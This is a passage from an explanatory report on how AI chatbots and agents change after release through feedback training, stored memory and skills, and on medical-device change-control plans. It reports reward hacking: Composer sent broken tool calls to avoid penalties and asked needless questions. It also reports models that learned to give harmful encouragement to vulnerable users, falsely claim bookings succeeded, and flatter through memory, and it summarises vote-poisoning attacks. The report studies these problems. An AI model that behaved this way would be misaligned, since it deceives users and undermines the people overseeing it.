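Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only roughly 280 more per million messages. Meta's team says helpfulness and safety were maintained, which seems generous for a version whose helpfulness score fell by 16%.

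The growing number of goodbyes was a case of reward hacking. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart. The most heavily trained version began to end conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The updated GPT-4o had instead encouraged people to keep talking, so a test written to catch the fault in one of these products would have missed it in the other.

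The main change in Meta's chatbot was a more cheerful tone, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers more often. Their error rate rose by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 when the prompt also stated what the user believed.

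### Targeting the few who reward harm

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training on user feedback in simulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the team trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

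They built four settings, and in each of them some harmful behaviour could earn approval:

- In therapy talk, users wanted encouragement for behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model learned to give it.
- In booking assistance, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In action advice, users were wondering whether to try something harmful and rated later answers higher if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks.
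- In political questions, users liked agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The original model had shown almost none of them, apart from some agreement on politics and some poor advice. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

In the therapy setting, the team then changed the mix of users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else proper advice. It could do this even when the descriptions did not call those users gullible.

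Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable, and that a harmful answer gains g in reward with each of them and loses l with anyone else. If the model must treat everybody alike, harmful answers raise the average reward only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the model can tell the groups apart, it can give harmful answers only to vulnerable users, and any gain raises the average. The background information that lets a product personalise its answers also lets the model learn to single out these users. Harm to so small a group would hardly change an average over all users, and detecting it takes a large sample.

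Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in data from ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely reporting success and learned instead to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

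These results show what training can produce under partly artificial conditions. All the ratings came from simulated users. The team calls the action-advice setting unrealistic because these users always had a good experience after taking the harmful action. In practice, developers also combine user ratings with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta did. But the argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harm, and evidence from real conversations suggests that such users exist.

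### How real users rate harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases of the most common problem, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

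The team also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern held across subjects.

The ratings depended on whether users had noticed the harm. When a conversation contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average. When users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements and showed signs of regret, ratings were well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-down could teach a model something in those cases, but not when the user still believed in a conspiracy that Claude had confirmed.

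Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Only the user, not the person described, could rate those responses.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful answers. Each one covered a whole conversation, raters saw no safer alternative, and people who rate may differ from those who don't. The team therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement, Claude produced up to 32 answers and the reward model picked one. Its picks were about as harmful as answers chosen without it. The broader training had apparently removed any preference for harmful answers that training on raw thumbs ratings might have created, but it hadn't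 made the reward model favour safer ones.

### People who rate in bad faith

Some users may give insincere feedback to change a product on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has an ordinary account and can only send prompts and vote on the answers. With a few hundred malicious interactions, such an attacker could make models repeat invented facts and false financial news, or write insecure code, when other people used them. Scores on general tests hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

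The experiments used small models, and in one set a tenth of the training examples were malicious. The malicious share would be much smaller at a company with millions of honest ratings. But Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their proportion. If so, honest ratings would dilute an attack less than one might hope. Companies can limit how much any one account contributes, though an attacker may have many accounts.

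Systems that improve a model's written instructions, rather than its weights, have a similar weakness. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found that these systems withstood manipulated questions fairly well but were much more vulnerable to manipulated feedback.

Learning from follow-up messages doesn't avoid the problem either. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot by itself distinguish well-meant messages from hostile ones, and that someone could gradually steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour. The method learns little from irrelevant replies, but hostile replies can be relevant. They suggest adding principles to the text the model reads alongside the user's message, to guide how it interprets feedback, but they didn't test this.

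### Cursor's training on live use

The code-editor company Cursor argues that real users make a product harder to corrupt. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains Composer, the model behind its programming agent. Each cycle takes about five hours and begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Software in the editor records how users respond, and Cursor turns those responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

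Fast training cycles keep the reward data current, which matters because rewards reflect the behaviour of the version they were collected from. The longer a company trains on old data, the more likely it is to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. However, fast cycles leave less time to examine each version.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a product with so many users, but two of the three figures measure the sort of user reaction that Cursor trains on, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

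Composer also learned to avoid penalties by sending broken tool calls, which are the requests it uses to read files or run commands. Cursor had been discarding training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to send one whenever it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose success scores +1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. Trying scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0, so breaking the call gives a better score. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

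Later, Composer began to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking the user to clarify instead of writing any. A good programmer asks when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward to keep that rate steady.

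### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do are "less forgiving", so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks in it.

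The argument for training on user approval is strongest where failure shows quickly. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the program crashes, the programmer finds out and complains, whatever the agent said about it. The Qwen Team's data support this. Its judge model was highly confident about 81.8% of the negative messages but only 18.7% of the neutral ones, and more than half of the complaints concerned errors in carrying out the task. *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful verifiers of what they want. *Position* (2026) argues that a company that largely disregards feedback after release gives up possible improvements indefinitely.

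Cursor's own cases fit its argument less well. In both, Composer gained by bypassing the link between users' reactions and its reward. The questions may well have annoyed programmers, but engineers caught the problem by watching the editing rate. Engineers can also catch such problems in simulation. When the Qwen Team added quality checks and monitoring to training on prepared software tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved without cheating rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

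Jackson and colleagues also write that a model must improve if it raises a reward that "truly captures what users want". That is nearly true by definition, but users can want something harmful. A reward that captured what users wanted at the time would still have favoured the flattering GPT-4o, because its testers wanted it. When users like harmful behaviour, feedback from real users protects a product no better than feedback from simulated ones. Real feedback may even be worse, since a person who becomes attached to a flattering chatbot comes back and rates it again. The model thus changes the people who supply its reward, as in performative prediction.

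Users also can't report problems they don't notice. An edit with a security hole can stay in a program for years because the program works, and training that rewards kept edits would reward that one too. An agent that reads private files it doesn't need would likewise be rewarded if the result is good and the user doesn't notice.

Longer tasks will probably make this more common. Cursor expects agents to work for hours before they return to the user, who will then judge a complete result. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be rarer but clearer. It will be clearer about the result, but one verdict on hundreds of actions gives little information about any one of them. Cursor had this problem while training Composer 2.5, when a single wrong tool call among hundreds barely affected the final reward. It responded by inserting a written hint at the point of the mistake and training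 the model on that step alone. This method requires a person or program to find the mistake first, which a user who sees only the finished work can't do.

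## Learning through stored memory and skills

An agent can pick up a bad habit from one good rating, even if nobody retrains its model, because it reuses the notes and skills it has stored. A *self-evolving agent* changes itself through its own experience, in this way or others. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes *misevolution* when they turn out to be harmful.

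### From one refund to a habit

An online shop might use an AI agent for customer service. A customer complains about a late parcel, the agent offers a refund, and the customer rates the conversation five stars. The software saves the conversation with its rating, and a language model condenses it into a note: "Offered refund for late parcel, customer very satisfied." A week later, another customer asks where their parcel is. The software searches the memory for similar cases, finds the note and adds it to the agent's input, and the agent offers a refund that nobody requested. This customer is pleased too, so the software adds a second note to the memory.

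Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's response as

y = π_θ([x; M(x)]).

Here x is the new request, M(x) is the set of notes retrieved for it, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is what the agent does. The weights never change, but the memory M grows. If someone emptied the memory, the agent would behave as it did on its first day, but customers might not return to their earlier behavior. Once word spreads that complaints bring refunds, more people will complain, and the memory will fill with more cases in which a refund ended a complaint.

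Shao and colleagues simulated such an agent for 100 rounds of customer service, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs recorded that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. After that it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten queries give only a rough measurement, but an engineer would have seen no warning trend in the earlier tests.

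### Four parts that can change

Shao and colleagues divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow, and found that learning could make each of them less safe.

- Some agents retrain their own model on tasks they invent. Every model the team tested became less safe after doing this, and the decline was gradual. One agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.
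- Some agents write small programs as tools and reuse them later. Across eight leading models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When offered outside software with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of it.
- The workflow is the sequence of steps through which a system handles a job. After an automatic search for a better workflow for programming, the share of harmful requests that one system refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked innocent. It produced three answers and combined them, which tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when that was the most harmful.

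To test memory, the team had a programming agent work through a set of software repairs three times and save the strategies it learned. The agent was built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. Before the repairs, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and carried out 0.6%. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded.

In a separate experiment, the team wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned high ratings over the one that served the user or the business. In one medical case, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Without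 the stored history, none of the models made an unsafe choice.

Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment. Nobody was training these models, but the ratings in memory steered them much as a reward would. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. It also brought the programming agent's refusals back up to 66.9%, still far below where they started.

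### Unsafe behaviour learned from harmless work

The refund agent had dealt with an unreasonable customer, but Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent could become less safe by doing only harmless work.

The researchers built agents on seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The agents gathered experience from ordinary tasks, either on working copies of websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks from three benchmarks and counted how many the agents carried out. In the main comparison, the agents stored their experience before the safety tests, and their memory stayed fixed during them.

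| Model | Harmful browser tasks (BrowserART) | Risky web tasks (Agent-SafetyBench) | Household hazards (SafeAgentBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

The three smaller Qwen3 models also became less safe on every benchmark. Some of the changes are small. Claude's increase on BrowserART, for example, amounts to six more tasks out of only 100. But safety fell in all 21 comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance.

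The team also ran agents that kept adding to their memory as they worked. Unsafe behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off, and no model returned to its starting rate. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for one Qwen3 model rose from about 52% to just over 55% and stayed there. The increase was modest, but the runs gave no sign that more experience would eventually correct the problem.

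To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without its memories and unsafely with them. Most of the notes explained how to get a task done, and hardly any explained when to stop. For example, a note about lighting a stove is harmless by itself but becomes dangerous when the next request is to set something on fire. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

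Longer inputs can also make models less reliable, so the team replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART had risen from 37% to 51% with a growing memory, but it was 38% with the extra instructions. The content of the notes therefore caused nearly all of the increase.

One remedy is to also store cases in which the agent refused harmful tasks. With these cases in memory, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent also began refusing ordinary requests and completed fewer of them.

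### Unsafe steps inside useful skills

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a stored skill contains both useful steps and a harmful one. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to set up a project and send its private settings outside the company, and the agent saves the procedure as the standard method. Months later, a colleague makes a harmless request for a normal project set-up, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks the colleague's settings.

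This happens only if the agent writes the unsafe step into a skill, retrieves the skill for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues erased everything except the skill library after every task so that they could observe each stage separately. Each test sequence alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones, 18 in all, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The team tested 21 combinations of four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) and various methods of writing skills.

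All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When harmless tasks replaced the harmful ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. A few harmful tasks are enough to create the problem. In two combinations studied more closely, the rate was 35.3% after three such tasks and 41.3% after nine.

Later revisions did not remove the unsafe steps from the skills. The methods revise a skill after each batch of tasks, but mixing harmless tasks into the batches changed the rate of harm by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Making a skill faster or more general does not require removing a step that never caused a task to fail.

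Learning skills helped agents complete more harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also made them carry out more harmful tasks in 17. A company that chooses a method by how much work its agents complete could easily pick an unsafe one.

Mao and colleagues built a defence called SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes them and again when it retrieves them. An automated critic estimates how risky a new skill is and marks the unsafe passages. A second component can only delete or narrow those passages. When a later task needs a skill, SafeEvolve favours useful skills with low risk, and it retires any skill that is repeatedly involved in harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP also replays harmless tasks to check that a repaired skill still works.

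The team tested these defences on OpenClaw with two skill-writing methods, alongside SecureClaw, an existing security add-on for that agent. The figures cover 150 runs in the new session.

| Defence | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

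SafeEvolve removed most of the harm, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks, probably because deleting an unsafe step can break the procedure around it. SafeEvolve-UP avoided nearly all of that loss. SecureClaw prevented harm about as well (7 harmful runs, against 6 for SafeEvolve and 8 for SafeEvolve-UP), and the agent completed more work. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that fewer unsafe skills came back into use, so there was less need for another safeguard to stop the agent at the last moment.

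### What the tests mean for consumer products

These experiments show that stored experience can make an agent less safe even when its weights stay fixed, and that this happens with many models and several kinds of memory. They don't show how often it happens to people who use commercial products.

Harmful tasks were far more common in these experiments than they would be in ordinary use. In the skill experiments, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious, and the team chose types of task already known to produce unsafe skills. The 40 cases with ratings came with histories written to make the wrong action look successful. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by having agents learn from harmless experience, but they still measured safety with harmful requests, which most users never make.

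The systems tested also differed from what customers buy. Claude Code and Codex both ran on MiniMax-M2.7 instead of their makers' own models. Zhao and colleagues' two memory systems came from research papers, and most of the models in all three studies date from 2024 and 2025. A vendor's product might also have filters that the researchers left out, or a memory that grows much larger than theirs did.

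The results are most relevant to agents that save procedures and act on them with little supervision. Consumer chatbots mainly store facts and preferences about one person, and researchers have studied a different danger in those products.

### Personal memory and sycophancy

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Several research teams have since tried to measure the effect.

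*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the most realistic data. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, about 90 each on average. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile and gave it to five models along with ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

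The profiles raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The full conversations had a much smaller effect on the three affected models, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a vendor could reduce sycophancy by rewording that instruction.

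Condensing a conversation can also lose the part that matters most. In *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), simulated users expressed a mistaken belief in one conversation, and a model later answered a related question that had a known answer. The team measured how often a model that had been right without any context switched to the user's mistake. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it had notes from one of three commercial memory systems instead, the rates were 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. On science questions, the rate stayed below 4%.

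The notes tended to preserve what the user believed and leave out the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, the rate with the worst of the three systems fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When users had been right, though, storing their views corrected 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions. Bensal and colleagues reduced the sycophancy by storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange.

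*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was about 97% on tests of sycophancy caused by memory, and 53% on tests of whether a memory from one part of a user's life intruded on an answer about another. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59% and 4%. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a test as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. Under this rule, a model that failed 69% of single attempts would have a failure rate of about 97% (1 − 0.31³). The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often a typical user meets these problems.

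*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate. The team counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Placing a matching profile of an invented user directly before the question raised this kind of agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. The team describes the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real products.

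The studies define sycophancy differently, so their percentages can't be combined. Together they make it likely that personal memory increases sycophancy in many models, though how much depends heavily on the model and on how the product writes and presents its notes. Memory can also give sycophancy a new form, in which an assistant "remembers" something the user never told it. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for this.

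Showing the model fewer memories reduces sycophancy, but it also withholds memories the model needs. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only memories that closely matched the question, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

### Deleting a memory and rolling back a model

Deleting a note may not fully undo a memory, because the product may already have used the note to write others. In the refund example, deleting the original conversation would leave the note about the satisfied customer and any general rule the agent had drawn from it. Undoing a memory looks easier than undoing training because someone can find and delete the text of a note, but they would also have to find whatever the product had derived from it.

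*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that consumer AI products can reveal information after users try to delete it. ChatGPT brought up a fact that a user had asked it to forget. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but still referred to it later, because it remained in the chat history. Gemini let the user delete individual prompts, but its later replies revealed what the deleted prompts had contained. These are single demonstrations, so they show that deletion can fail, but not how often.

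A larger test gave similar results. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget something. They checked whether the information was gone, whether unrelated memories survived, and whether the system could still learn similar facts. No system handled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) correctly from end to end. The systems either left the information where simple questioning could recover it or deleted far too much.

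Ohrimenko argues that when a product deletes a message, it must also delete every reply the model wrote with that message in its input, every reply that drew on those replies, and so on. This requires a record of what each piece of text came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that systems that merge old notes into summaries often destroy that record. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) notes that saved skills and cached answers can also remain after their source is deleted.

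Even with a perfect record, complete deletion can erase a large share of a product's memories. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), the software typically wrote each memory from more than a hundred earlier messages, and forgetting 1% of the messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories. A memory based on 137 messages has about a 75% chance of including at least one from a random 1% (1 − 0.99^137). Products that draw each memory from only a few messages would lose much less.

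Restoring a model's earlier weights removes a fault even if no one knows which example caused it. A vendor could do the same with memory by keeping dated copies and restoring an old one. But the user would lose every useful note written after that date, and the vendor would still need to know when the bad note first appeared.

Restoring an earlier version of a model does not change the memory stored separately from it. If a sycophantic version has filled a user's memory with flattering notes, those notes stay in the database after the vendor withdraws that version, and the restored model reads them in the next conversation.

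## Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

The effects of a bad update can remain after a vendor withdraws it, so vendors have good reason to set limits before release on what a product can learn. These limits define the *permitted range of change*, within which the product may change without a new safety assessment. A shop might let its customer-service agent learn to vary the tone of its replies but never the size of a refund. The maker of a diagnostic program might retrain it on new scans as long as it still finds at least 90% of tumours.

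The shop's rule limits what can change, while the diagnostic company's rule limits the result. Most products need both limits, because a permitted change can have harmful results, and a product can score well on its tests despite a change that nobody thought to test.

### Locking, approving each change, or approving a plan

The most developed examples come from medical devices. A regulator can require manufacturers to lock their models, or it can review important changes, either one at a time or through a plan that covers several future changes.

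China's medical regulator does not allow a device to learn while doctors are using it, as Liu and Yu (2026) explain in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. The device must be locked, so that the same input always produces the same result. A manufacturer can prepare a new version, but it must submit any major change for a separate review. Changing the algorithm normally counts as major. Retraining the same algorithm on new data counts as major only if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the registered version.

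That criterion depends heavily on the size of the test. A test on 100 patients could easily miss a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 86%, but a test on 10,000 would show it clearly. A significant improvement triggers a review, just as a decline does.

The United States traditionally reviewed significant changes one at a time, and still does for most devices. In 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without asking again. Plans are optional, according to the FDA's webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025).

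### The three parts of a US plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts, and the August 2025 version keeps them.

| Part | What the manufacturer writes | Invented example: software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance expected afterwards | Retrain every six months on X-rays from more hospitals; add no other diseases |
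| Modification protocol | How the company will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Find at least 90% of cases at hospitals that supplied no training data, and lose no more than 2 points in any age group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol limits the risks | The model could come to depend on one scanner's image style, so test it on every make of scanner |

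Most of the work goes into the modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. The FDA expects the test data to be independent of the training data, generally to come from different sites, and to represent the patients the device is intended for. Each change in the description needs its own methods and measures in the protocol.

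The impact assessment must consider the changes together as well as one by one. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why, since each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself.

When a new version is ready, the manufacturer checks that the plan describes the change, that it followed the protocol, and that the version met the pass marks. If so, it can release the version and keep a record of its reasoning. If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the plan no longer covers it, and the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Departing from an authorised plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which lets the FDA seek to seize it.

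Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a plan, the law also requires the company to compare its new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the manufacturer later changed under the plan.

The guidance covers both manual updates to a model and automatic updates by software, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". Even so, a plan permits only specific changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns manufacturers not to treat a plan as blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

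### Fibresolve, an update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs, from chest CT scans. Doctors must distinguish IPF from more than 200 related diseases. When the scan is inconclusive, they may need to remove a piece of lung, an operation that kills some patients. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

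Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The software combines the two models' outputs, but uses version 1 if any of the extra information is missing.

The plan required version 2 to meet the same minimum standards as version 1. Its sensitivity, the share of IPF patients it identifies, had to exceed 30%, and its specificity, the share of patients without IPF it correctly classifies, had to exceed 80%. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning the results had to rule out a loss of 10 percentage points on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

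| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Across all 300 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, and for specificity from −0.5 to +3.7. Version 2 therefore passed, but the data do not establish that it is better than version 1. It found 37 of the 83 IPF patients instead of 34 and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, and these totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two.

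IMVARIA intends the software for thin-slice scans. On those, the confidence interval for version 2's specificity extends down to 76%, so its advantage over the 80% minimum is less certain. Both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value, so the extra information did not improve detection of the mild cases that doctors find hardest to recognise.

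The FDA had already relied on the same 300 patients when it authorised version 1, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did no independent validation. Reusing one group saves a lot of time and makes the comparison precise. But if a company tests enough candidates on the same patients, one may pass by luck. The 10-point margin could also let sensitivity fall with each update until it reached the 30% minimum, if the company compared each version only with the one before.

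IMVARIA trained version 2 of Fibresolve on the same group of patients as version 1 and chose the new inputs itself, so Fibresolve did not learn from its users. It is a locked product whose maker has permission to replace the model. In China, the same update would probably have counted as a major change because it added a new kind of model, even though the results hardly differed.

### How many devices have plans

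In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had such a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could obtain one, but they could not identify what was stopping the others.

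Plans have become more common in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes were to retrain the model, improve the algorithm or make the device work with more equipment. The public summaries mentioned neither continuous performance monitoring nor how much data drift would trigger retraining. Manufacturers may have given the FDA these details in confidence, but hospitals that buy the devices can't check them.

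Devices that learn continuously seem to be rare or absent. When the FDA published its guidance in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were locked. By June 2026 the FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, and *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) still describes marketed devices as generally locked. That allows for exceptions, but Fibresolve, which has the most thoroughly documented update under a plan, is not one of them.

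### Turning limits into decisions

Afdideh and colleagues argue that American and European rules set goals for manufacturers but not methods for meeting them. The rules do not specify, for example, which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or how to detect drift reliably. The team built AEGIS, a system that retrains a model, tests the result and recommends what to do with it.

They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. AEGIS assessed an initial model and ten retrained candidates on a fixed set of 4,067 patients, using these rules:

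| Output | Main trigger in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 66%, specificity below 60%, or too large a fall from the first version |
| Conditional approval | Moderate drift in the incoming data |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm, issued separately | Severe drift that puts the version already in use at risk |

The comparison with the first version can be written as

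m(vₜ) ≥ m(v₀) − d,

where m is the sensitivity, v₀ the first version, vₜ the candidate and d the tolerated loss. The first version had a sensitivity of 72.3% and the tolerated loss was 1.5 points, so a candidate needed 70.8%. When the researchers mixed another hospital's records into the training data, the candidate scored 70.2%. AEGIS sent it for clinical review even though it was comfortably above the 66% floor. Oddly, the next candidate scored only 69.7% and received approval, and the table of results gives no reason for the difference.

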